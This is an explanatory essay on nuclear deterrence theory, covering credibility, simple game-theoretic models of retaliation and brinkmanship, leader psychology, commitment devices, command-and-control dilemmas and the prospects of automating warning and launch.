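# Leaders, Institutions and Machines in Nuclear Deterrence

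## Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons, which nine states now have. The threat is mostly to punish, since a state that cannot stop incoming missiles can still threaten to devastate the country that sent them. Deterrence aims to keep things as they are. States can also use threats to make an adversary give something up, which scholars call compellence. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports a general view that compellence is harder than deterrence, partly because everyone can see that the target gave in.

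A threat of this kind works only on someone who believes it. Credibility is the degree to which an adversary believes that the threatening state will carry out its threat. The adversary must also believe that it will escape punishment if it complies, a condition that Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, takes from Thomas Schelling, the economist whose books of 1960 and 1966 shaped much of the later writing on deterrence.

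The first requirement for a believable threat of nuclear retaliation is that the state making it would still have weapons left after an attack. Strategists call attacks on a rival's nuclear weapons, and on the systems that launch them, counterforce. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked, and it requires weapons that can survive, such as missiles in hardened silos or in submarines. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to Schelling's Nobel prize, draws the counterintuitive conclusion that a state trying to prevent war should shelter its missiles rather than its cities. In a passage quoted by openDemocracy, Schelling described two gunmen facing each other in the Wild West. If both are sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither gains by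 shooting first, and neither has much reason to fear that the other will. In a nuclear crisis, this condition is called crisis stability.

Missiles that survive an attack still need an order to launch. Somebody has to learn of the attack, decide how to reply and get the decision to crews who can confirm that it is genuine. The people, sensors, links and procedures that do this make up nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, and an attacker can target them too. A decapitation strike aims to kill or cut off the leaders who could order retaliation. If it works, submarines may survive intact but never receive an order. The United States has relied partly on speed to deal with this threat. According to Winnefeld (2019), a retired US admiral, it built the ability to respond while under attack, before it loses most of its nuclear forces, its command system and even the president.

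### A game with two moves

Even if the weapons, the leader and the links between them all survive an attack, the threat to retaliate is still hard to believe. A very small game shows why. The attacker moves first and chooses whether to attack. If it attacks, the defender chooses whether to retaliate. The payoffs are invented for illustration.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
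| Attack, and the defender holds back | +10 | −100 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | −100 | −110 |

Game theorists solve games like this by backward induction. They work out what a rational player would do at the last decision, then step back to the decision before it. Here the defender decides last. Its cities have already been destroyed, so its payoff is −100 if it holds back. Retaliating would not restore them and may well provoke something worse, such as another round of missiles, so the payoff for retaliating is −110. The defender therefore holds back. The attacker can foresee this, so it compares +10 for attacking with 0 for not attacking, and attacks.

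Before an attack, a defender wants to be the sort of state that retaliates, but once the attack has happened it has no reason to retaliate. Brams and Kilgour describe the same puzzle for the Cold War superpowers, which would seem better off suffering some destruction than responding and bringing on an all-out exchange. Schelling's work on commitment later inspired the economist Reinhard Selten to turn the point into a formal requirement called subgame perfection, which rules out any solution that rests on a threat the player would not carry out when the time came.

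In *Double deterrence*, Zagare (2023) complains that classical deterrence theory got round the problem by treating leaders as rational when someone threatens them but irrational when they make threats themselves. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, openly called for the appearance of irrationality in 1959: "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". The alternative theory that Zagare built with Marc Kilgour requires rational choice at every step. It counts a threat as credible only if the player would actually prefer to carry it out, which is a narrower sense of the word than the one above. If the defender's −110 is changed to −90, it prefers to hit back, so its threat passes this test and the attacker does not attack. But the attacker would still need a reason to believe that the defender's payoff is −90.

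Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* adds a third move to the two-move game, letting the challenger back down after the defender resists. If the challenger would rather back down than fight, it may never make its demand, even though the defender does not want a fight either. So deterrence can sometimes succeed without a credible threat. This is more reassuring in a slow dispute over territory than against a surprise missile attack, which nobody can call back.

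### How likely retaliation has to be

The attacker in the game was certain that no reply would come. Real attackers are unlikely to be, and it takes surprisingly little doubt to change the result. Call the probability of retaliation *p*. An attack then brings −100 with probability *p* and +10 otherwise, so on average it is worth

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

Not attacking is worth 0. Attack therefore stops paying once *p* exceeds 10/110, or about 9 percent. More generally, if an unanswered attack gains *g* and retaliation costs *L*, the threshold is

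*g* / (*g* + *L*).

If the gain rises to 50, the threshold rises to a third. If the gain stays at 10 and the loss is 1,000, the threshold drops to about 1 percent. The 9 percent is only an illustration, and the calculation rests on the strong assumption that an attacker calmly weighs average outcomes. Still, the worse retaliation would be compared with the prize, the less likely it has to be to deter an attack.

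Uncertain retaliation can even help the defender. In the game, carrying out the threat makes the defender lose an extra 10 points, and a promise of certain retaliation commits it to that full loss. A one-in-ten chance of retaliation still deters, but the defender loses only one point on average. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives this as one reason why Schelling liked threats that leave something to chance, since a threat is easier to believe when its maker stands to lose less from it.

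But not attacking is worth 0 only if waiting is safe. Suppose the attacker sees a 10 percent chance that the other side will launch at it anyway, with the same loss of 100. Waiting is now worth −10, and the threshold doubles to 20/110, about 18 percent. Daniel Ellsberg, then at the RAND Corporation, worked out how likely an American strike would have to seem before Soviet leaders preferred to strike first, and called that probability the critical risk (*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, 1960). The critical risk concerns the chance of suffering a first strike, whereas the 9 percent concerns the chance of retaliation, but the method is much the same. Ellsberg thought the framework was at most "a machine for asking useful questions".

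None of this solves the defender's problem yet, because backward induction gave a retaliation probability of zero, which is below every threshold. Nine percent is a modest target, but something still has to raise the probability to that level.

### The leader or the arrangements

Credibility might come from the leader. A president whose capital has just been destroyed may be furious, grieving or convinced that duty demands a reply, and an attacker would be unwise to count on such a person to calculate calmly. Some leaders may cultivate a reputation for recklessness. Others may practise brinkmanship, coercing an adversary by raising a shared risk of nuclear war that neither side fully controls. On this leader-centric view, whether deterrence holds depends on the rationality, emotions and choices of the people who can order nuclear use. The threat can deter even if nobody is sure the leader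 would retaliate, because no sensible attacker would risk losing 100 to gain 10 by relying on the leader's restraint.

Credibility might also come from what the state did beforehand. Pre-commitment means binding oneself in advance to a response, so that it no longer depends on a choice made at the time. A state can write standing orders, give lower commanders authority to launch, or build machinery like the Soviet Perimeter system, which could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker once the leadership had gone silent. On this institutional view, deterrence depends on the rules, organisations and command systems that a state sets up before a crisis. In the game, the state tries to remove as much of the last move as it can, so that nobody is left to choose between payoffs of −100 and −110 when the attack comes.

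In *When Decapitation No Longer Matters*, a working paper on automated retaliation, Shaoyuan Wu (January 2026) contrasts a leader-centric tradition, which looks for stability in rationality and discretion during the crisis, with institutional pre-commitment. The distinction is useful, but many of the classic authors fit partly on both sides of it, Schelling above all. Schelling wrote of leaders that it does not always help to seem "fully rational, cool headed, and in control of one's country". Yet one of Schelling's stock examples of commitment is the general who burns the bridges behind his own troops, and after that the general's state of mind hardly matters. The philosopher Gregory Kavka, in *Moral paradoxes of nuclear deterrence*, credits conflict theorists, Schelling in particular, with both the idea that a deterrer may do better by being irrational and the idea that a deterrer may do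 better by having fewer options. Wu cites the same book by Schelling in describing each side.

### Always and never

Whichever view is right, the people who build and run nuclear weapons have to meet conflicting requirements. Political leaders want the weapons always to be available, even after a surprise attack, but never to go off by accident or without proper authority. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, call this the always/never dilemma. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, the political scientist Scott Sagan writes that the American military commands "have been asked to do the impossible".

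A coded lock on a warhead prevents a thief or a rogue officer from using it, but it also stops a loyal crew that has lost contact with whoever holds the code. A decapitation strike is meant to cut crews off in this way. Giving crews the code would solve this problem, but rogue officers would then have it too.

Feaver and Geers apply the same logic to pre-delegation, in which a leader authorises lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Such a commander must be able to act when nobody higher up can answer, and so must hold everything that a valid order requires. An unauthorised order from that commander would therefore look valid to everyone further down. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, unusually strict civilian control, and some of the measures that secure it make the first two demands even harder to reconcile.

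Warning of an attack raises a similar problem. In the Carnegie Endowment (2019) essay on American launch decisions, Winnefeld describes two disasters. The president might be unsure about a real attack and not launch, or might launch missiles that nobody can recall when there is no attack. Better sensors would reduce both risks, but for any given quality of evidence, a president who demands more certainty before launching is less likely to launch by mistake and more likely not to respond to a real attack.

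The 9 percent calculation covers only the "always" half. A state could easily clear that threshold by setting its missiles to launch at the slightest alarm. But its rival would then gain less by waiting, as in the case above where the threshold rose to 18 percent. This is why Lonergan's condition about reassurance matters. The state would also risk starting the war it wanted to prevent. Davis (2019) argues in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* that the United States should put more weight on the "never" half, meaning control and the avoidance of accidents and unwise use, as it modernises its NC3. Arceneaux, in an essay for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, argues that states endanger stability when they let lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis.

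### What automation can mean

Automation could make retaliation more certain, but it could also make mistakes more likely. The size of each effect depends on the kind of machine and the job it has. Schwartz and Horowitz distinguish hard-coded systems, which follow rules that people wrote beforehand, from machine learning, in which a program draws inferences from patterns in training data and then works without explicit instructions. They classify Perimeter as hard-coded. Engineers can read and debate the rules of a hard-coded system, though a situation may still arise that nobody foresaw. A trained model has no such list of rules to inspect, and there is very little data on nuclear war to train it with.

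A machine can help with warning, by sorting radar and satellite data and flagging a possible attack. It can give advice, by modelling scenarios or recommending a course of action. It can also launch nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz limit automated nuclear use to a computer system that, once someone has turned it on, could launch weapons without further human intervention. A system that cannot act until a person approves has a human in the loop. Wu's argument concerns launch, specifically what Wu calls delegated execution, in which a machine carries out retaliation under rules that leaders set earlier.

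In practice the jobs overlap. A launch system might follow a simple fixed rule but be triggered by a warning system that learned from data, so the rule is only as reliable as the warning system's guess. A leader who keeps sole authority to launch may have only minutes to consider a machine's report. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) describes AI in nuclear and related systems as speeding up decisions and improving warning and targeting, while adding vulnerabilities that could lead to unintended escalation. Some of AI's influence comes from outside NC3, through tools that a ban on automated launch would not cover. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* gives the example of language models that staff use for mission analysis, which can amplify other inputs to a nuclear decision.

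## The view that stability depends on leaders

In the United States one person can order a nuclear launch, and in Russia a very small group can, so it makes sense to look for the source of deterrence in how these people think. Rationalists assume that leaders weigh risks against stakes, and they expect the leader who will accept more risk to prevail. Scholars who start from psychology expect leaders to misread one another, panic and want revenge, and some think deterrence works partly because of these tendencies.

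### Competing in risk

A rational leader would not deliberately start a nuclear war against a rival that could destroy the leader's country in return, but might still choose to risk one. Schelling (1980) devoted a chapter to this idea, "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A leader makes this kind of threat by making a war neither side wants somewhat more likely, rather than by promising to launch. The leader might, for example, blockade an island or put bombers on alert, and keep it up until the other side gives way.

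Schelling pictured two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would die. But one can step closer to the edge, or dance on the loose gravel, and the other may prefer to concede. Schelling's favourite real example was a fighter pilot "buzzing" another aircraft, or flying dangerously close to it.

How much risk should a leader accept? Let *W* be the gain from winning the dispute, *C* the cost of conceding and *D* the cost of nuclear disaster. Suppose that standing firm leads to disaster with probability *r* and otherwise to a win. On average, standing firm is then worth

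*W*(1 − *r*) − *Dr*,

while conceding is worth −*C*. Standing firm is better if *W*(1 − *r*) − *Dr* is greater than −*C*. Collecting the terms in *r* gives *W* + *C* > *r*(*W* + *D*), so standing firm pays as long as

*r* < (*W* + *C*) / (*W* + *D*).

With *W* = 10, *C* = 10 and *D* = 100, the limit is 20/110, or about 18 percent. That is a high chance of nuclear war to accept when the prize is only a tenth as large as the loss from war. The numbers are invented, and raising *D* to 1,000 lowers the limit to about 2 percent.

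A rival with the same *W* and *D* who would lose 40 by conceding has a limit of 50/110, or about 45 percent. As the risk climbs, the first leader drops out at 18 percent and the rival wins. Theorists call the difference between their limits the balance of resolve. If both leaders knew both limits, the less resolved one would concede at once and neither would run any risk. Brinkmanship is dangerous because they don't know, and each may keep going in the hope that the other is about to stop.

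The formula also assumes that the other side gives in if disaster does not happen. In a real crisis, a leader may run the risk for a day and win nothing. Schelling likened this to playing Russian roulette repeatedly. Suppose a crisis carries a 3 percent risk of nuclear war each day. The cumulative risk is nearly 17 percent over six days and 19 percent over seven, so a leader with a limit of 18 percent would hold out if victory seemed six days away, but not seven. By the seventh morning, however, the first six days' risk has passed. If the rival now seems about to give in, the leader weighs only that day's 3 percent and holds out again. Leaders can therefore end up taking far more risk than they would have accepted at the start, even if each day's calculation is correct.

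Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, complained that military strength plays almost no role in the standard accounts, largely because theorists had assumed it away. Powell's own model includes a trade-off between power and risk. One of its main results is that a challenger uses less military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models two states that disagree over something valuable, but not valuable enough for either to launch a nuclear first strike. They may still fight a conventional war over it, and that war could turn nuclear. The conventional forces each side builds therefore affect both who would win and how likely disaster is, whereas the simple formula treats *W* and *r* as separate.

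The standard rationalist example is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In this account, President Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba made shooting more likely, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles because he would tolerate less risk than Kennedy. This is plausible but hard to check. Nobody measured either leader's tolerance beforehand, and inferring it from who gave way would be circular. Kennedy also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey, which made it easier for Khrushchev to concede.

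In Schelling's theory, too, leaders only partly control the outcome. They choose how much risk to create, but the uncertainty, Schelling wrote, "must come from somewhere outside of the threatener's control".

### Leaders who misread each other

A leader who compares risks with stakes may badly misjudge both. In the example above, a leader who puts the risk at 10 percent when it is 30 will stand firm when conceding would be better. The political scientist Robert Jervis spent much of his career studying such errors and wrote a book about them, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In a 1968 article, Jervis argued that leaders tend to see an adversary as more united and more tightly controlled than it is, even though they know how divided their own government is. They therefore tend to mistake a blunder by a junior officer on the other side for a deliberate move.

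Jervis, Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein followed this with *Psychology and Deterrence* (1985), a book of case studies. Lebow and Stein were especially interested in wishful thinking. A leader who feels compelled to act, because of trouble at home or a worsening position abroad, may come to believe that the other side will not respond, since the alternative is too unpleasant to face. Lebow studied Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, and Stein studied Egypt's attack on Israel in 1973. If Lebow and Stein are right, making a threat more credible may not be enough to deter an adversary who has a motive for disbelieving it.

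But deterrence failed in all these cases. Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal objected in 1989 that failures alone cannot show how often deterrence works, because a leader who considers attacking and decides against it leaves much less evidence for historians to find. The case studies are better evidence that misperception happens than that it is common.

### Chance and choice together

Jervis, Lebow and Stein treat psychology mostly as a reason deterrence fails. Pauly and McDermott, political scientists at Brown University, argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that psychology is also a reason nuclear threats can work at all.

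This view starts from a gap in Schelling's account. After an accident, somebody still has to decide to start a nuclear war, unless a state has built a doomsday machine. If that person is certain to be rational, the accident adds no risk of all-out war, and a threat based on accidents should frighten nobody. Powell raised a similar objection in 1985. Schelling's followers mostly avoided it by writing as if events escalate by themselves.

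Pauly and McDermott answer that the decision itself is unpredictable. A leader can have full control of the weapons and still be angry, frightened, proud or mistaken. The adversary cannot predict what the leader will do, and perhaps the leader cannot either. Chance can therefore coexist with choice, and a threat can be credible even when the decision stays with the leader. They redraw Schelling's cliff with ledges part of the way down. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps hurt, and must decide whether to climb back up or go further down.

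They describe three ways in which chance enters a crisis: accidents, failures of self-control and loss of control over other people. Leaders can make accidents more likely, for example by raising alert levels or sending forces close to the enemy. On 27 October 1962, near the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Under standard alert procedures, the American fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles. On the same day, a Soviet crew shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Neither leader had chosen these events, but Khrushchev had to decide what the stray aircraft meant, and Kennedy had to decide whether to bomb the site that had shot down the other one. Kennedy held back, but a leader who read the shooting as an order from Moscow, the error Jervis warned of, might have chosen differently.

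Failures of self-control include panic, rage, and launching on a false belief about what the enemy is doing. Drawing on experimental psychology, Pauly and McDermott report that angry people take more risks and are more confident of winning, while frightened people are more pessimistic and cautious. A crisis can easily produce both emotions, so it is difficult to predict whether a leader will take risks or be cautious. People who harm others usually think they are right to do so, and may enjoy it. As the number of victims grows, people often become less sensitive to each one's suffering, an effect psychologists call psychic numbing.

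Diplomats have tried to use such emotions. During the 1973 war in the Middle East, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Henry Kissinger that people in Moscow "have become so angry, they want troops". In 1991 the American secretary of state, James Baker, warned Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, "the American people would demand vengeance". Pauly and McDermott leave open whether these appeals worked, but the examples show that experienced officials thought an adversary might believe a threat driven by anger even if it would not believe one based on calculation.

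A leader can lose control of subordinates, allies or the enemy. In September 1944 the head of the Royal Air Force, Charles Portal, told Arthur Harris to concentrate British bombers on German oil and transport. Harris kept bombing cities, and only 6 percent of his bomb tonnage in October went to oil targets. Giving commanders advance authority over nuclear weapons increases the number of people who might defy orders as Harris did. A leader can also lose control by starting a limited war, because the enemy then decides how to respond. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Kennedy told NATO's commander that selective nuclear attacks could demonstrate resolve, but admitted that they might provoke an unrestrained pre-emptive attack.

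Pauly and McDermott's most instructive case is from 1757. The French general Montcalm, besieging the British at Fort William Henry, warned them that he might not be able to restrain his Indigenous allies once the guns opened fire. The British held out for another week and then surrendered on a promise of safe passage. The allies, who had come a long way for plunder, felt cheated by these terms and attacked the British column as it left. Montcalm had used the danger of losing control of his allies to press the British to surrender, and he did lose control, but only after they had surrendered.

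### Revenge and the second strike

Most of this concerns crises in which nobody has yet used a nuclear weapon. Revenge matters most for the defender in the two-move game, which has already suffered the attack and gains nothing by retaliating. McDermott, Anthony Lopez and Peter Hatemi had earlier argued that the desire for revenge explains why leaders readily commit themselves to retaliation that looks irrational, including a nuclear second strike. In *Don't Be So Confident in Nuclear Decision-Making* (2023), a shorter essay for a general audience, Pauly and McDermott write that few people doubt that a strategic nuclear attack would provoke a vengeful reply.

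In the game, a leader who values revenge at more than 10 points prefers to retaliate. Given how people usually respond to the killing of their families and fellow citizens, an attacker would have to be oddly confident to put the chance of facing such a leader below the 9 percent threshold. This is the strongest argument for the leader-centric view. It requires only a survivor who can give the order, not special machinery or an unusual leader.

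Revenge is less useful for compellence than for deterrence. The expectation of revenge gives both sides a reason to leave things as they are, but someone who faces a demand may become angry enough to resist it. The political scientist Marika Landau-Wells drew this distinction in an H-Diplo roundtable (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023) on Pauly and McDermott's article *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*. She pointed to seven experiments in which people who felt victimised, and who could respond by reflex, chose to escalate.

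### Which leaders run risks

If deterrence depends on leaders, it should matter who they are. Pauly and McDermott mention upbringing, alcoholism and lack of sleep, and add that narcissism is more common among leaders than among other people. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, argues that because adversaries differ in their values, worldviews and appetite for risk, a government should study why a particular leadership might hold back and fit its threats to those reasons.

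The broadest statistical evidence comes from ordinary wars and disputes. Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans found in *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011) that leaders who fear removal by force, which often ends in exile, prison or death, are more likely to start conflicts than leaders who expect to leave office peacefully. In the formula for tolerable risk, *C* is the harm that conceding would do to the person who decides, which can be far greater than the harm to the country. If conceding would probably get a leader killed, *C* might be 90 instead of 10, which raises the tolerable risk from 18 percent to 91 percent.

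In *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis studied the lives of more than 2,000 leaders before they took office. They found that former rebels were more likely to start conflicts, as were leaders who had served in the military but never seen combat. Leaders therefore differ in ways that a rival could learn about in advance, but hardly any of the conflicts in such data involved a decision about nuclear use. A leader's willingness to start a border clash may be a poor guide to what they would do after a nuclear attack, when even a cautious leader might want revenge.

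### Pretending to be mad

If an unpredictable leader is more frightening, a calm one might gain by pretending to be unpredictable. President Richard Nixon told an aide, H. R. Haldeman, that he wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war, and called this the "Madman theory". In October 1969 Nixon backed it up with a secret alert in which eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew towards Soviet airspace and then circled nearby. The alert was dangerous even though Nixon was only pretending to be mad. One base used untrained crews to load the weapons, and two of the aircraft flew so close together that a later military report called the operation unsafe.

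Nixon's threats did not work. A senior North Vietnamese diplomat, Nguyen Co Thach, later explained that Hanoi could see American troops going home, so Nixon's stick was getting "smaller and smaller". Dobrynin concluded that Nixon was not a strong leader. According to Pauly and McDermott, the North Vietnamese saw Nixon as a manipulator in full control of himself. They add that, because he drank heavily, Nixon probably had less self-control than he or the North Vietnamese supposed.

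A more convincing performance might have failed too, because someone who believes that a leader is mad has little reason to think that giving in will bring safety. In *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021), Roseanne McManus compared many leaders by how often news reports described them as mad. McManus found that such a reputation harms general deterrence (the discouragement of challenges outside a crisis) and sometimes harms bargaining in a crisis, though it may help under certain conditions. McManus had suggested in an earlier article that a leader does best by seeming extreme about one issue. This would explain the findings, because an adversary could expect such a leader to calm down once that issue was settled.

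Joshua Schwartz found somewhat more support for the strategy in the five survey experiments reported in *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023). Perceived madness brought limited advantages against foreign adversaries, but it also reduced leaders' support at home, which could weaken them abroad. Survey respondents may not react as presidents would in a crisis, and the leaders McManus studied acquired their reputations for many different reasons. Still, neither set of results gives a leader much reason to try the strategy, and a leader can have a reputation for wanting revenge after an attack without pretending to be mad.

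### When the source of credibility is also the danger

The emotions that make a leader likely to retaliate might also make that leader launch over an insult or a false alarm. The two-move game gives a rough idea of how much this weakens deterrence. Suppose an attacker thinks that an angry leader would retaliate half the time. An attack is then worth 10 − 110 × 0.5, or −45. Waiting is still better unless the attacker sees at least a 45 percent chance that the leader will launch even if not attacked. So a dangerous leader can also be an effective deterrent, at least if striking first would not limit the damage. In this example, a leader with a 10 percent chance of launching unprovoked would still deter attack, despite being a danger to everyone.

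Pauly and McDermott accept the danger and conclude that nuclear crises are even less stable than the traditional theory implies. In the H-Diplo roundtable, Joshua Rovner of American University doubted that the psychology they describe produces much leverage. In his view, if leaders overestimate an adversary's competence and unity, as Jervis argued, they will not readily believe that its forces are about to have an accident. They will assume that a madman is acting and answer an attack by a rogue commander with anger instead of concessions. Rovner also thought that leaders who hint at accidents and uncontrollable subordinates reveal that they are unwilling to make a direct threat. Pauly and McDermott replied that they agreed in principle but that the net effect was still unclear.

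Rovner's criticism is a stronger objection to brinkmanship than to deterrence by revenge. An attacker who overestimates the defender's unity and competence will also overestimate its ability to strike back.

Landau-Wells raised a different problem, that a leader's private rage cannot deter an adversary who cannot imagine it, but noted that imagining it takes no special intelligence, since people routinely guess at others' feelings from their own. Landau-Wells was more critical of Schelling's analogy of climbers on a ledge, arguing that it explains little about how two states become enemies. Pauly and McDermott conceded that building on Schelling's analogies may have constrained them.

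Stein, writing nearly four decades after *Psychology and Deterrence*, questioned whether leaders know their own preferences. People sometimes discover what they want only by seeing what they choose. If so, a leader could not assign values to *W*, *C* and *D* before a crisis, and no spy could obtain them. Pauly and McDermott agreed, and suggested that Vladimir Putin might not know where Russia's red lines in Ukraine were until somebody crossed them. Stein did not regard that war as a fair test of Schelling's strategy, because by the time of the roundtable Russia had made veiled verbal threats without putting its strategic nuclear forces on alert. The United States had responded by ruling out direct combat and then sending Ukraine more powerful weapons in small steps, watching Russia's reaction each time. Pauly and McDermott observed that Schelling would not have advised a state to advertise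 its restraint in this way, but that expectations on both sides had still become fairly stable.

Rovner also argued from history that psychology could have led to nuclear war in many ways since 1945 but never has. Rovner suspected that leaders are simply afraid of these weapons. President Eisenhower backed away from massive retaliation soon after suggesting it, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev reportedly turned pale when he saw estimates of the effects of a nuclear war in Europe.

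There have been too few nuclear crises to support strong conclusions about how reliably leaders avoid nuclear war. Pauly and McDermott count about twenty. If each had carried an independent 5 percent chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all twenty without one would have been 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Even at 14 percent per crisis, it would have been about 5 percent. The absence of nuclear war therefore rules out the idea that crises usually end in one, but it doesn't show whether leaders were reliably afraid or fairly lucky. No state able to retaliate with nuclear weapons has suffered a nuclear attack either, so the claim about revenge rests on how people behave in much smaller conflicts. Pauly and McDermott want more experiments, interviews and analyses of war games.

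In the meantime, they propose limiting leaders' freedom with checklists like those that launch officers already follow, and requiring more than one person to agree before anyone uses nuclear weapons. Requiring agreement need not ruin deterrence. Suppose each of two people would retaliate after a real attack with probability 50 percent, and would launch on a false alarm with probability 10 percent. If both must agree and they judge independently, the chance of retaliation falls to 25 percent, still well above the 9 percent threshold, while the chance of a mistaken launch falls to 1 percent. In practice they would probably see the same warning data and share the same fear, so the gain would be smaller. An attacker could also prevent a reply by killing only one of them, unless a replacement had been arranged beforehand.

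## The view that stability depends on command institutions

Before an attack, a state has to decide who takes over if its leader is killed and who holds the launch codes, write standing orders, and build command posts. On the institutional view, these preparations largely determine whether it will retaliate, and the leader's mood on the day matters much less.

Scholars who stress institutions make different claims about them, and a reader could accept one and reject the others. Commitment theorists, Schelling above all, argue that a state makes its threats believable by giving up the freedom not to carry them out. Peter Feaver, Bruce Blair and Scott Sagan study the organisations that control nuclear weapons. They examine who can physically launch a weapon, whether the command system would survive an attack, and how it might go wrong. Vipin Narang argues that how a state sets up its arsenal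 determines which attacks it can deter.

### Giving up the freedom to choose

Two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. One pulls off the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. That driver can no longer swerve, so the other has to. Writers often credit this story to Schelling, but Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist formerly at the RAND Corporation, told the best-known version in 1965.

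Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, had worked out the logic with a less dramatic example. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller won't believe a refusal to go higher, since both know that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Any higher price would now cost the buyer more than $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth. The buyer would therefore rather lose the house than pay more than $16,000, and the seller can accept that price or keep the house.

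A defender facing nuclear attack wants to commit itself to retaliating in the same way. The adversary has to know about the commitment, just as the other driver has to see the steering wheel thrown away. Stanley Kubrick, who consulted Schelling while working on the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), built its plot on a failure to do this: the Soviet Union has built an automatic doomsday device but hasn't yet told anyone. Real governments have a good reason for secrecy, however. Narang (2019) points out in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* that an adversary that had mapped a state's command system might be able to disable its whole nuclear force. A state therefore has to reveal enough to make its commitment believable without showing an attacker how to disable its forces.

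The commitment also has to be hard to reverse. Schelling noticed that the seller could find the third person and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. The third person would probably accept, because otherwise the buyer will pay $16,000 and the third person will win nothing. One remedy is to send a messenger with fixed instructions and make sure nobody can reach the messenger in time to change them. A submarine crew with standing orders and a broken radio is in much the same position.

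Finally, the conditions for retaliation must be clear. Schelling thought a threat was most credible if it left "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion". An adversary that doesn't know which acts would trigger retaliation may hope that its plan won't, or may trigger it by accident. The adversary must also be able to avoid the trigger. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each bound by an offer as soon as they sign it. If their letters cross in the post, both are bound to incompatible offers and there is no sale. If two drivers in a game of chicken both throw away their steering wheels, neither can avoid a crash.

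### Tying hands and sinking costs

Most commitments penalise backing down but do not make it impossible. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways in which leaders can show that they are serious. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty they face only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the threat. They sink costs by spending resources at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, that they cannot recover whatever happens next. According to Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, scholars often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon made this distinction.

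In the two-move game, the defender gets −100 for holding back after an attack and −110 for retaliating. If the defender has tied its hands, holding back brings an extra penalty *k* and is worth −100 − *k*, so the defender prefers to retaliate when *k* is more than 10. If the defender has instead sunk a cost *s*, its payoffs are −100 − *s* for holding back and −110 − *s* for retaliating, so it still prefers to hold back by 10.

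Sunk costs can nevertheless be evidence that a government cares about an ally, since one that cares little will not spend heavily to protect it. Spending on nuclear weapons shows that a government could avenge its own destruction, but it is poor evidence that it would. A government that would never retaliate wants to avoid a nuclear attack at least as much as a vengeful one does, so it would be just as willing to pay for an impressive arsenal.

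In Fearon's model, leaders can make a threat credible by tying their hands, which means arranging to be penalized if they don't carry it out. They generally do better this way, even though it carries a greater risk of war. But it is hard to see who would impose the penalty after a nuclear attack. Voters can punish a president who breaks a promise to defend an ally, but they may be unable to punish one who doesn't retaliate for an attack on them. If no penalty is enough to make a leader retaliate, the remaining option is to make holding back impossible.

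### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn took this idea to its extreme in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he asked readers to imagine that $10 billion would buy a device able to destroy all human life. Its owners bury it thousands of feet underground and connect it to a computer that monitors hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device. A Soviet leader who ordered such an attack would automatically kill the entire Soviet population.

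Elsewhere in the book Kahn listed six desirable qualities in a deterrent. A paper from the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn co-founded, gives them as frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The doomsday machine does very well on the first four. Kahn wrote that, apart from the danger of coding errors, it would seem to be the ideal way to deter a direct attack.

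Kahn still rejected the machine, mainly because of what would happen if it failed. A failure, Kahn wrote, "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Suppose, for illustration, that ordinary forces leave a 1 percent chance each year of an attack that kills 100 million people, an average of one million deaths a year, and that the machine would prevent every deliberate attack. About three billion people were alive in 1960, so a machine that killed everyone by mistake once in 3,000 years would also cause an average of one million deaths a year. It would have to be more reliable than that to be worth having, and nobody could test it.

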